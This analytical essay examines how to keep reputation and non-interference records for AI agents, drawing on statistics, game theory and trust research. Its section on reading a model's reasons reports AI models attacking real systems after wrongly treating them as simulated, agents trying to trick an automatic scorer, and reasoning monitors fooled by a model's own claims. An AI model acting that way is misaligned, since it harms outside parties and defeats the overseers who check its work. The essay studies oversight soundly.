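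*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) uses the example of a robot that can open a gate for a person by pressing a switch that works 70 per cent of the time. If the robot promises to open the gate with a probability of 0.9, it has to be prepared to press again if the first press fails, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If both presses fail, the person is stuck but the robot has kept its promise. A robot that planned to press only once broke its promise, even if the switch worked and the person got through.

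A crowd may also gather near the switch, making it less rewarding for the robot to stay. The robot may change its plan, but only to one that still gives the promised probability, as measured from when it made the promise. A provider that discovers something more rewarding to do is therefore still bound by its promise. Durfee and Singh leave open what an agent should do if it learns that the switch works less often than it thought. Holding it to its original plan might then be pointless, but if it could change plans freely whenever its beliefs changed, its promise would mean nothing.

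This good-faith standard suits promises whose success depends partly on luck. It works less well as an excuse for A, because A releases the hold itself, and no bad luck with a switch comes between its decision and the result. A's checks may have been careful enough to make a mistake very unlikely, which would be a good reason to expect better next time, but A still broke the rule.

Durfee and Singh admit that their standard is hard to apply from outside. In a dispute over medical care, an unbiased expert can go through the doctor's decisions one by one. In an open system, other agents see the outcomes but not the decisions or reasoning that produced them, so Durfee and Singh wonder whether certification could play a larger role.

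#### Reading a model's reasons

AI companies are in the expert's position with their own models, since they can read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Anthropic's experience suggests that this access is less decisive than it sounds. In July, it described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

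The investigators had several reasons to doubt Mythos 5's account. They showed the responses the model had received from outside systems, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps.

The investigators also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the network was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent with or without those signs. When the data included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. When asked whether it might be doing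 real harm, the model admitted the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when the investigators described the question as private.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, no goal beyond the assigned task and no evidence that the model knew it was being dishonest.

The other two models from the July report had different reasons. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often in reruns that hinted otherwise. The research model carried on with the attack in most reruns, although it had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself in the original run. By Durfee and Singh's standard, the policy that those reruns reveal would matter much more than one lucky stop.

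As an outside check on OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 records, including the agents' reasoning. They found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The inquiry covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's own report.

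No haulage company will get this kind of access to a competitor's agent, and few disputes over a slot would justify the expense. For most entries, the managers will have to record what A did and what A says about it, and leave A's motive open.

### When most accusations are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations when interference is rare. Suppose the terminal's agents have 10,000 interactions, of which 10 involve interference. An automatic monitor catches 80 per cent of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the innocent ones:

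correct accusations = 10 × 0.8 = 8

false accusations = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share that are correct = 8/(8 + 99.9) ≈ 7 per cent

About thirteen in fourteen accusations are false. If the managers recorded every accusation, an innocent agent with 1,000 interactions would have about 10 on its record, and one with 100 interactions would have about one. The count would mostly reflect how many interactions each agent had.

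Cutting the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching more of the real cases. If the rate fell to 0.1 per cent, about 44 per cent of the monitor's accusations would be correct, whereas catching all 10 real cases at the current false-alarm rate would bring the share to only 9 per cent. The managers could also send every accusation to a second check before entering it. If this check were as accurate as the monitor and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 6.4 of the 8 real cases and about 1 of the 99.9 false ones, so about 86 per cent of the entries would be correct.

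When Anthropic widened its search in August, it first scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. Reading even 1 per cent of those by hand would have meant reading 92,000 records. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

The hard part of adding a second check is making it independent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well make the same mistake. At the terminal, a check based on A's explanation would tend to fail when A was wrong about the hold, so the second check should use something A did not write, such as the hold's expiry time or the camera at the yard gate.

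The two checks together also miss more of the 10 interferences than the monitor alone does, 3.6 compared with 2. Unless someone complains, each missed interference will go into the record as a time when the agent left the others alone.

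## Judging reliability from a clean record

Suppose agent D has attempted 1,000 bookings at the terminal and succeeded in 950. It has also had 1,000 exposures (occasions when it wanted a slot that another agent held), and the log contains no breach. Even if the log is perfect, the managers have a good idea of how well D books slots but a much poorer one of how often it will interfere.

For a success rate of p in n attempts, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

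margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For D, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so its true success rate probably lies between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. The same formula doesn't work for D's breaches, because an observed rate of zero gives a margin of zero, which would wrongly imply that 1,000 clean exposures prove D will never interfere.

### The rule of three

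The managers can instead ask which breach rates would make D's clean record surprising. If D breaches in a fraction p of its exposures, each time independently of the others, its chance of n clean exposures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. At the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean exposures, D may still interfere 0.3 per cent of the time, or once in 333 exposures. Its rate could be higher, but then a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty.

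A margin of 0.3 points in the breach rate can matter more than one of 1.4 points in the success rate. In the earlier haulage example, a success was worth 10 and an interference caused a loss of 2,000. With those values, an error of 1.4 points in D's success rate is worth 0.14 per task, while a breach rate of 0.3 per cent instead of zero means an average loss of 6 per exposure.

By the same rule, D needs about 30,000 clean exposures to show that it breaches less than once in 10,000. Agent A, in the original story, came across 40 live holds in a quarter. At that pace, 30,000 exposures would take 750 quarters, or nearly 190 years. A single breach would raise the requirement to about 47,000. Pooling evidence from 750 terminals running identical copies of D would yield 30,000 exposures in one quarter, but managers would learn about the software in general and little about any one owner's settings.

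Real logs also omit some breaches. The two checks in the earlier example together caught 64 per cent of interferences, so 1,000 exposures without a recorded breach provide only as much evidence as about 640 under perfect monitoring. This raises the upper limit on D's breach rate from 0.3 to about 0.47 per cent.

### Cars and aircraft

The same problem came up earlier with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any at the time, would need 12.5 years to do this, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.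 Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

Those figures assume that nobody dies. If people do die, the testers must observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the testers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

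Under their formula, the terminal's managers would need about 1.2 million exposures to show that an agent breaches 20 per cent less often than a limit of 1 in 10,000. A non-interference record can therefore help them exclude bad agents, but it probably won't help them rank the good ones.

The standard for aircraft software is stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

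Butler and Finelli found an exception, which is that the wait shrinks if a system rarely receives inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the wait falls to 16 days. This helps little with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, but it suits a booking agent, which encounters few live holds in a day. If the managers staged one hold a minute, D could get through 30,000 in three weeks. The staged holds would have to resemble real ones closely enough that D couldn't tell them apart.

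Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the difficulty in another way. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

P(no failure for a further t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. An observer needs some other reason to be more confident than that, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system. In one example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure has to more or less believe the claim before testing starts.

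### Turning a record into a rating

Platforms usually want a single number to put beside an agent's name. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, calculate one from r good outcomes and s bad ones:

rating = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate of good behaviour is, given r good outcomes and s bad ones. The rating is the average of that distribution. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

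The formula adds one good outcome and one bad one to every agent's record. An agent with no history therefore starts at 0.5, which Jøsang and Ismail regard as neutral. For interference, 0.5 is hardly neutral, because it predicts that the newcomer will release half of the live holds it meets. Agent A, with 31 good outcomes and 9 bad ones, scores 32/42, or 0.76, which ranks it well above a newcomer that has done nothing wrong.

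The managers can choose a more realistic starting point. If newcomers typically breach once in 100 exposures, the managers could start each newcomer's record with 99 imaginary clean exposures and one imaginary breach. After ten clean exposures, D's expected breach rate is 1/12, or 8 per cent, under the original formula and 1/110, or 0.9 per cent, under the revised one. After 1,000 clean exposures, the rates are 0.10 and 0.09 per cent, so the starting point matters mainly for agents with short records.

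Because agents may change, Jøsang and Ismail also let a platform discount old outcomes. Each time a new outcome arrives, the platform multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a factor between 0 and 1. This works badly for rare harm. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of a record can never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, so an agent with a million clean exposures would still have an expected breach rate of 1/12. A breach would also lose more than 99% of its weight after 44 clean exposures. To express rates near 1 in 10,000, the platform needs a factor of about 0.9999.

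What the platform counts can affect a rating even more. A tried to book 500 slots and released 9 live holds. If the platform treats every attempt without a release as a good outcome, A has 491 good outcomes and 9 bad ones, and scores 0.98. If the platform counts only exposures, A scores 0.76. The higher score is inflated by 460 attempts in which A met no live hold and so had no chance to show restraint.

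The managers can also overcount real exposures. If D looks at B's hold every minute for an hour and leaves it alone, they should record one exposure instead of sixty, because D's sixty decisions are hardly independent. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that trivial ones do not dominate the rating. But a weight of 10 would count 100 clean exposures as 1,000, which overstates the evidence. The managers could avoid this and still limit the influence of trivial exposures by giving the most serious ones a weight of 1 and trivial ones less.

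### What a single breach is worth

The beta formula adds 1 to r for a good outcome and 1 to s for a bad one, yet the managers can learn far more from one breach than from one clean exposure. Suppose that careful agents breach once in 10,000 exposures and careless ones once in 100. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

new odds of carelessness = old odds × (chance of the outcome if careless)/(chance of the outcome if careful)

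A breach multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.0001, which is 100. A clean exposure multiplies them by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.9901. The number of clean exposures that cancels one breach is therefore:

ln 100/(−ln 0.9901) ≈ 463

If nine in ten newcomers are careful, D starts with a 10 per cent chance of being careless. One breach raises this to 92 per cent, and it then takes 463 clean exposures to bring it back to 10 per cent.

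These numbers depend on how often careless agents breach. If they breach once in 1,000 exposures instead of once in 100, a breach multiplies the odds that D is careless by only 10. But D then needs about 2,560 clean exposures to cancel it, because each clean exposure does less to distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

When judging ability, a success is often more informative than a failure. If strong agents solve a hard scheduling problem 60 per cent of the time and weak ones solve it 1 per cent of the time, a success multiplies the odds that an agent is strong by 60, while a failure multiplies them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. After one success and four failures, the odds are still about 1.6 times their starting value. A fifth failure brings them below it.

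The arithmetic is the same for conduct and skill. An outcome is strong evidence when one kind of agent almost never produces it. If strong agents fail at an easy task once in 10,000 attempts and weak ones once in 100, a single failure is as strong a sign of weakness as a breach is of carelessness. Restraint is likewise informative where most agents would interfere. In tests by Xie and colleagues, AI agents interfered deliberately in more than half of the runs. If careful agents held back 60 per cent of the time in such a test and careless ones 1 per cent, a single act of restraint would multiply the odds that an agent is careful by 60. Managers who stage exposures can therefore learn faster by making interference tempting.

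The factor of 100 also depends on the breach having really happened. The monitor in the earlier example catches 80 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of innocent cases. It would raise an alarm in about 1.0 per cent of a careful agent's exposures and about 1.8 per cent of a careless agent's, so an unchecked alarm multiplies the odds of carelessness by only 1.8. If a second, independent check of the same quality confirms the alarm, the factor is about 40.

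### How people judge good and bad acts

People also infer more about a person from some acts than from others. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) write in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that "hitting a home run once makes us home run hitters", even if we strike out afterwards, while someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after years without another theft. They attribute this to assumptions that Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer described in 1979. People assume that only a skilled person can perform brilliantly, though even a skilled person can have a bad day. They also assume that only a dishonest person will behave dishonestly, though even a dishonest person will behave honestly when it pays.

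In the 1980s, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed the more general explanation that people give most weight to diagnostic acts, meaning acts that help to tell one kind of person from another. Immoral acts tend to be diagnostic because they are rare. *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected “positivity bias”* (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments from 2013 that support this. Participants thought that immoral acts were rarer than moral ones and competent acts rarer than incompetent ones, and the rarer acts changed their opinions more. If participants were right about the frequencies, their reasoning was close to the Bayesian calculation.

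The pattern is weaker for everyday behaviour. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017) found that Italian and American participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. Suppose they put these chances at 30 and 20 per cent. An unfair act should then multiply the odds that someone is unfair by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a fair act should multiply the odds that someone is fair by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, so the fair act would be the better evidence. Rusconi and colleagues suspect that participants were protecting themselves, since it is safer to prepare for a fair person to behave unfairly than to count on an unfair person to behave fairly.

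Bad news about a person usually changes opinions more than good news does, but the reverse can be true when the news puts a past act in a new light. In the first experiment by Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 122 adults read stories in which a second fact changed how someone's act looked. In one, a fishing boat captain decides against nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Participants learned, in either order, that the captain sold dolphin fins on the black market and that the nets would have put crew members out of work. Across the stories, opinions moved further when the second fact was favourable. In a later experiment, this effect disappeared when the new information was unrelated to the original act.

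In a study by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson, participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' homes and took precious things. The participants' automatic reactions to him became positive when they learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. When they read instead that he had rescued a different child from a train track, their reactions improved but stayed negative.

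The managers could follow the same principle with A's entry. If they find that they had told A to clear the bay, A did not interfere and they should correct the record. If A shows only that it has behaved well since, the breach stays on the record, and each clean exposure lowers the odds that A is careless by about 1 per cent.

#### Apologies and denials

An accused agent or its owner will usually respond to the accusation. In two experiments with people who knew little about the accused, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues compared apologising with denying responsibility. An apology restored more trust after an accusation of incompetence, but a denial restored more after an accusation of dishonesty. An apology admits guilt but also signals an intention to do better. Admitting a failure of skill does little damage because people readily forgive a bad day, whereas admitting dishonesty confirms the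 kind of failure that people find most revealing about someone.

Denial is risky, however. In the same experiments, when evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had apologised recovered more trust than people who had denied the accusation. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), a follow-up by the same team, reports two laboratory studies in which silence was a poor response to both kinds of accusation, since it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

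It is less clear how well the advantage of denial carries over to organisations. Fuoli et al. note in *Denial outperforms apology* that crisis communication specialists have generally recommended apologising. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 participants in which an organisation responded to its own ethical failure. Participants found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to apologise, and this credibility helped to restore trust, but apologising also did some damage.

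These experiments measured willingness to trust, and a response that restores trust may be weak evidence of how the accused will behave next. At the terminal, a denial should count only if A can point to a mistake in the log. Otherwise, the managers would reward agents for being persuasive. An apology deserves attention if it comes with a change that the managers can test, such as a corrected clock.

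### When one bad mark counts for too much

Managers are right to give a breach more weight than a clean exposure when careful agents rarely breach and the managers have confirmed the breach. This becomes a bias when they treat the breach as final. If the terminal expelled every agent after one breach, it would eventually lose most of its careful, long-serving agents, because an agent that breaches on average once in 10,000 exposures has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach over that many exposures. A careless agent with only 50 exposures has about a 60 per cent chance of a clean record, and would probably stay.

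Counting breaches without counting exposures is a mistake. If an agent has one breach in 10,000 exposures, the managers can be almost certain that it belongs with the careful agents, because its 9,999 clean exposures would offset 21 breaches. People who hear that a colleague once embezzled rarely know how many opportunities the colleague has passed up, which may be one reason such reputations last so long.

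Being cautious about serious harm is different from judging an agent unreliable. A vaccine yard may sensibly refuse an agent that a gravel yard accepts, even if both estimate a 10 per cent chance that the agent is careless. The vaccine yard would be biased only if fear of losing vaccines led it to raise that estimate to 50 per cent.

### Updates, new tools and higher stakes

All these calculations assume that D's breach rate stays the same, but D's owner could replace the AI model behind it overnight. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that software changes are improvements. A bad repair can do unlimited harm, and they see no way to become confident in a repaired program except by running it for a long time without a failure.

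They also ask how far a developer's past successes can vouch for its next product. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will succeed after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If D's maker has released nine good updates, the chance that the tenth is good is 10/11. Suppose that D was certainly careful before the tenth update and that a bad update would make it careless. Its expected breach rate is now:

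(1/11) × 0.01 + (10/11) × 0.0001 = 0.001

This rate is ten times D's old rate, and a longer record for the old version would not lower the new one. The managers would need about 460 clean exposures from the new version to reduce the chance that D is careless from 1 in 11 to 1 in 1,000.

The staged tests by Anthropic and OpenAI showed that a model's behaviour can change sharply with its version or the software around it. A record should therefore list the model's version, instructions and tools.

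A new tool can make an agent's record obsolete even if the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that the same operating system can perform very differently at different sites. Suppose the terminal's software used to prevent D from releasing other agents' holds, and an upgrade removes that block. D's clean record is then no evidence of restraint, because D could not have released those holds before. D might also gain a tool that rearranges a whole day's bookings at once. It has no exposures with that tool, and a single mistake could strand thirty drivers.

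A clean record may also include little evidence about behaviour when the stakes are high. Perhaps only 20 of D's 1,000 clean exposures involved a slot that it badly needed. With 20 exposures, the equation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 14 per cent for D's breach rate on such occasions. D may also be behaving well when little is at stake so that it can take advantage later. The managers can show the gap in evidence by listing exposures separately for low, medium and high stakes.

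They could keep part of an old record by applying Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor once at each update, instead of after every exposure. A factor of 0.05 would turn 10,000 clean exposures into 500, so the new version would still start with more credit than an agent with no record. But the right factor depends on how closely the new version resembles the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that for software. A fresh test is easier to defend, and at one staged exposure a minute, the new version could complete its 460 exposures in less than eight hours.

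## Whether a good record keeps an agent from interfering

In their calculations about D, the managers treat its breach rate as fixed, like the failure rate of a light bulb, which doesn't change when someone counts the failures. But D and its owner may know about the record, and either could behave better because of it.

A record can therefore reveal what an agent is like and give it a reason to behave. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) connects these functions with two standard problems in hiring. A client cannot see how good an agent is or what it does on the job. For example, an AI agent that charges by the length of its output has a reason to pad it. Reputation helps with both problems, because past jobs are evidence of quality and an agent that wants future jobs could lose them by behaving badly.

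A capability record mostly does the first job, since A's owner mainly wants to know whether A can get slots. A non-interference record has to do both, because an agent that can recognise a live hold, and so can leave it alone, may still release it if it would gain by doing so.

### Why a long record may stop motivating

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) is the classic analysis of how reputation motivates people at work. In its basic model, a manager's results have three parts:

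output = talent + effort + luck

Nobody knows the manager's talent, including the manager. Employers see only output, and in each period they pay what they expect the manager to produce. Effort therefore doesn't raise current pay, but it raises output, which makes the manager look more talented and raises later wages. Employers allow for this effort and aren't fooled by it, but the manager keeps working because slacking would make them look less talented.

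The incentive to work hard fades as employers learn about a worker's talent. If what employers know at the start is as informative as one period's output, an extra unit of output in the first period raises the next wage by half a unit. In the hundredth period it raises the next wage by only 1/101, because employers average it with everything they already know. Effort falls towards zero unless talent keeps changing, in which case employers never finish learning. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in the mathematics but found the results qualitatively the same.

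This fading does less damage to a capability record than to a non-interference record, because a talented manager who stops working hard is still talented. If D leaves holds alone only to build its record, it has less reason to continue as that record grows, and B has no other protection.

The method from the last section for judging a single breach makes this worse. If an agent commits a breach after 9,999 clean exposures, the managers will still be almost certain that it is careful. Forgiving one breach would be right if they only wanted to know what D is like. But if D's owner knows that they will forgive it, the record gives D little reason to hold back. The managers could avoid this conflict by setting a penalty for each breach in advance and applying it regardless of the agent's history.

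The kind of news in the record also matters. In an MIT lecture, *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment and customers learn about that quality from occasional events. If the events are breakthroughs that only a good firm can achieve, a firm with a high reputation has little to gain from another one, so it stops investing until its reputation slips. If they are breakdowns that only a bad firm suffers, a firm with a high reputation has the most to lose and keeps investing, while a firm with a low reputation may stop.

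A breach is much more like a breakdown than a breakthrough, although careful agents occasionally commit one too. So if readers react strongly to each breach, the record should give agents with good records the most reason not to interfere. It will give the least reason to agents like A, which has already released 9 holds out of 40 and has little to lose by releasing one more.

Software updates may help here. Wolitzky also describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can make an effort. If firms never change, steady effort cannot last. After a long run of good results, one bad result would hardly hurt the firm, so it would start making less effort. Customers foresee this, and a good name loses its value. If there is always some chance that a different firm has taken over the name, customers keep judging it by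 its latest results, and effort can continue if it costs the firm little enough. An update makes D's old record weaker evidence, which also stops D's owner from treating the record as settled.

### When restraint pays

The prisoner's dilemma with varying stakes, which Smith and desJardins used for their tournament, shows how high the stakes can be before an agent gains more by defecting than by keeping its reputation. If one defection ends cooperation for good, the agent does better to cooperate only when the current round's stake is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average stake, where γ is the probability of another round.

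At γ = 0.8 the limit is 4. The tournament's exponentially distributed stakes stay within that limit in 1 − e⁻⁴ of rounds, or 98 per cent. The other 2 per cent are the rounds with the highest stakes, and they account for 5e⁻⁴ of the total value, or about 9 per cent, so a partner who counted only rounds would underestimate its risk.

The formula assumes that every future round would have been cooperative. That is too generous, because both players can work out that cooperation will fail when the stakes are high, which makes the future less valuable and gives them less reason to hold back today. Suppose they both defect whenever the stake exceeds some limit m, and neither punishes the other for it. The limit then has to satisfy:

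m = γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − (1 + m)e⁻ᵐ)

The last factor is the share of the value in rounds where the players still cooperate. At γ = 0.8 the limit falls from 4 to about 3.4, and the unprotected rounds account for about 14 per cent of the value. At γ = 0.75 the simple formula gives a limit of 3, but the corrected one has no solution above zero. Each reduction in the limit makes the future worth less, which reduces the limit again, until the players never cooperate. This happens whenever γ is below about 0.77, so a fairly small drop in the chance of meeting again can end cooperation entirely.

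Imperfect detection also weakens restraint. The two checks in the earlier example caught 64 per cent of interferences. If a defection had only that chance of being detected, the simple limit at γ = 0.8 would fall from 4 to 2.56. The agent would still behave well in 92 per cent of rounds, but the other 8 per cent would account for about 28 per cent of the value.

The terminal differs from the game in one important way. A player who suffers a defection can stop cooperating, but B can't stop sharing the terminal with A. A loses something only if the managers or other companies act on its record, for instance by suspending it. Restraint then pays while:

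gain from interfering ≤ chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a slot is worth 10 to A, as in the earlier haulage example, and the chance of being caught is 64 per cent. Any penalty above 10/0.64, or about 16, is enough to deter A, and losing access for two bookings would cost it about 20. The interference may cost B 2,000, but the penalty only has to outweigh A's gain, so a modest one may prevent a lot of harm. It will not stop an agent that interferes by accident because its clock is fast, or one that faces an unusually valuable slot. If missing the ten o'clock slot would lose A's owner a contract worth 5,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 7,800.

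### When fear of blame makes an agent useless

A stronger incentive to avoid blame isn't always an improvement. Wolitzky's lecture sets out a 2003 example by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which concern for reputation ruins an honest mechanic and helps nobody.

Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the customer's payoff is 1 for the right repair and -2 for the wrong one. A good mechanic cares about customers and shares these payoffs. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, which gives customers an average payoff of -0.5, so they avoid any mechanic they think is bad. Future customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not what the cars needed.

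Suppose that customers give up on a mechanic after 100 new engines in a row. A good mechanic has by chance replaced 99, and the next car really does need an engine. Replacing it would end the business, while a useless tune-up would hurt this customer but prove that the mechanic isn't the bad kind. With these payoffs, a good mechanic who values each period at more than three quarters of the one before will do the tune-up. The customer foresees this and stays home, so business ends after 99 engines instead. The mechanic then has the same problem after 98, and that customer stays home too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first customer, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, however rare bad mechanics are.

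This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some work, but the benefit to both sides shrinks towards nothing as the mechanic becomes more patient. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) extended the result to a wider class of games. It also considered a third kind of mechanic, who always does the right repair regardless of reputation. According to Wolitzky, a few of these make almost no difference. With the payoffs above, customers are sure to hire if they think the chance of getting this kind of mechanic is more than one in three.

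Something similar could happen at the terminal. Suppose the managers let agents release a hold when its lorry has broken down, so that someone else can use the bay, but the published record shows only how many holds each agent has released. A careful agent such as D would find it hard to distinguish itself from A. After a few justified releases, D might leave the next broken-down lorry's hold in place to protect its non-interference record, and the bay would stand empty.

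The mechanic's problem arises because customers see the repair but not the fault. The managers can avoid it by recording the circumstances of each release, as they did when they recorded when B's hold expired. They should list the breakdown report beside the release and not count the release as a breach.

A capability record is also a partial safeguard against agents that avoid blame by doing nothing, because such an agent will miss slots its owner wanted and its success rate will fall. But if another company's lorry would have used the empty bay, neither of D's records will show that it was too cautious.

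### Replacing a spoiled identity

So far A has kept its record, but its owner may be able to register it again under a new name. The benefit of doing so depends on how the platform treats newcomers. In the last section, the managers started each newcomer with 99 imaginary clean exposures and one imaginary breach, which gives an expected breach rate of 1 per cent. An agent with one real breach in 50 exposures has an expected rate of 2/150, or 1.3 per cent, so it would look better as a newcomer. The same is true of any agent with one breach in fewer than 100 exposures.

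The managers could make this unprofitable by treating newcomers with more suspicion, but that would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that some disadvantage of this kind is hard to avoid when anyone can freely take a new name.

An agent with a long record has more to lose by misbehaving, but it can also have more to gain. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose business depends on its score and the length of its record. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money its clients have entrusted to it. This is fraud against clients, not interference with bystanders, but the agent faces a similar choice between keeping its reputation and making a quick gain.

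In the paper's simulations, the standard fee is 6 per cent of the business an agent handles, and a dishonest agent can take 70 per cent of one period's business. Suppose the agent values each period at 0.9 of the one before, and that reputations change very slowly. Staying honest for ever is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6 times its current business, which is less than the 0.7 it could take at once. Only the cost of starting again under a new identity deters it. In the simulations, re-entry costs 0.05, where 1 is the most business an agent can have in a period, and a new identity brings in 0.01 of business. A better reputation brings an agent more business, and so more to steal. From these figures, the agent stays honest while its business is below about 0.45 and absconds once it is larger.

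A more patient agent, which values each period at 0.95 of the one before, stays honest at any size because honesty is worth 1.2 times its current business. A better reputation can therefore strengthen or weaken discipline, depending on how the gain from one betrayal compares with the value of all future fees.

Gatta and colleagues also compare making an agent that cheats start again under a new identity with letting it keep its old identity at a lower score. In their simulations, starting again generally deterred cheating better, because the agent lost its whole history instead of keeping most of it. So a platform can undermine its own records by forgiving cheating under an old identity too easily, as well as by handing out new identities, because an agent that is free to choose will take whichever option leaves it better off.

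### Whether a language model can have a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, even if new names are expensive. Ratings attach to an agent's name, but the name doesn't determine how the agent will act. A person who takes a new name keeps the same character and memories, but a language-model agent can keep its name while everything else changes. The agent is a combination of a model, instructions, stored memories and tools, and its owner can replace any of them without telling anyone. Changing the instructions may be enough to change how the agent acts. In one study they cite, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

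Punishment is also ineffective. A model's internal settings do not change while it is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from a penalty unless someone writes the lesson into its stored memory, which the owner can edit. Deleting the agent achieves little, since an identical copy can start within seconds. Hu and colleagues conclude that a reputation system is worse than none, because people will rely on it. An agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and then exploit its rating in a single large one. They prefer systems that restrict agents in advance and monitor them as they act.

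This is a serious objection to records kept under an account name. It looks weaker once the two jobs of a record are separated.

One way to make the record reveal what an agent is like is to tie it to a particular combination of model, instructions, memory and tools. Hu and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which any change to the combination would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation, and cryptographic proofs would show that the owner hadn't changed it secretly. They leave open how small a change should count. If every new stored memory counts, D will never have a record longer than a day. Copying makes punishment futile, but it helps here because evidence from 750 terminals running the same software can be combined. The main weakness of this approach is that it can't prevent an unchanged model from acting differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

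A record can give a reason for good behaviour even if it belongs to the agent's owner. The model doesn't have to care about its reputation if the company that runs it will lose business and can switch to a better model. Reputation works on companies, which have no feelings either. Hu and colleagues reply that it works because shareholders and executives suffer the consequences, which seems to support keeping the record in the owner's name. They accept that this is feasible today, when most agents have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, because people will be blamed for actions they could hardly control, and eventually as some agents operate without an owner.

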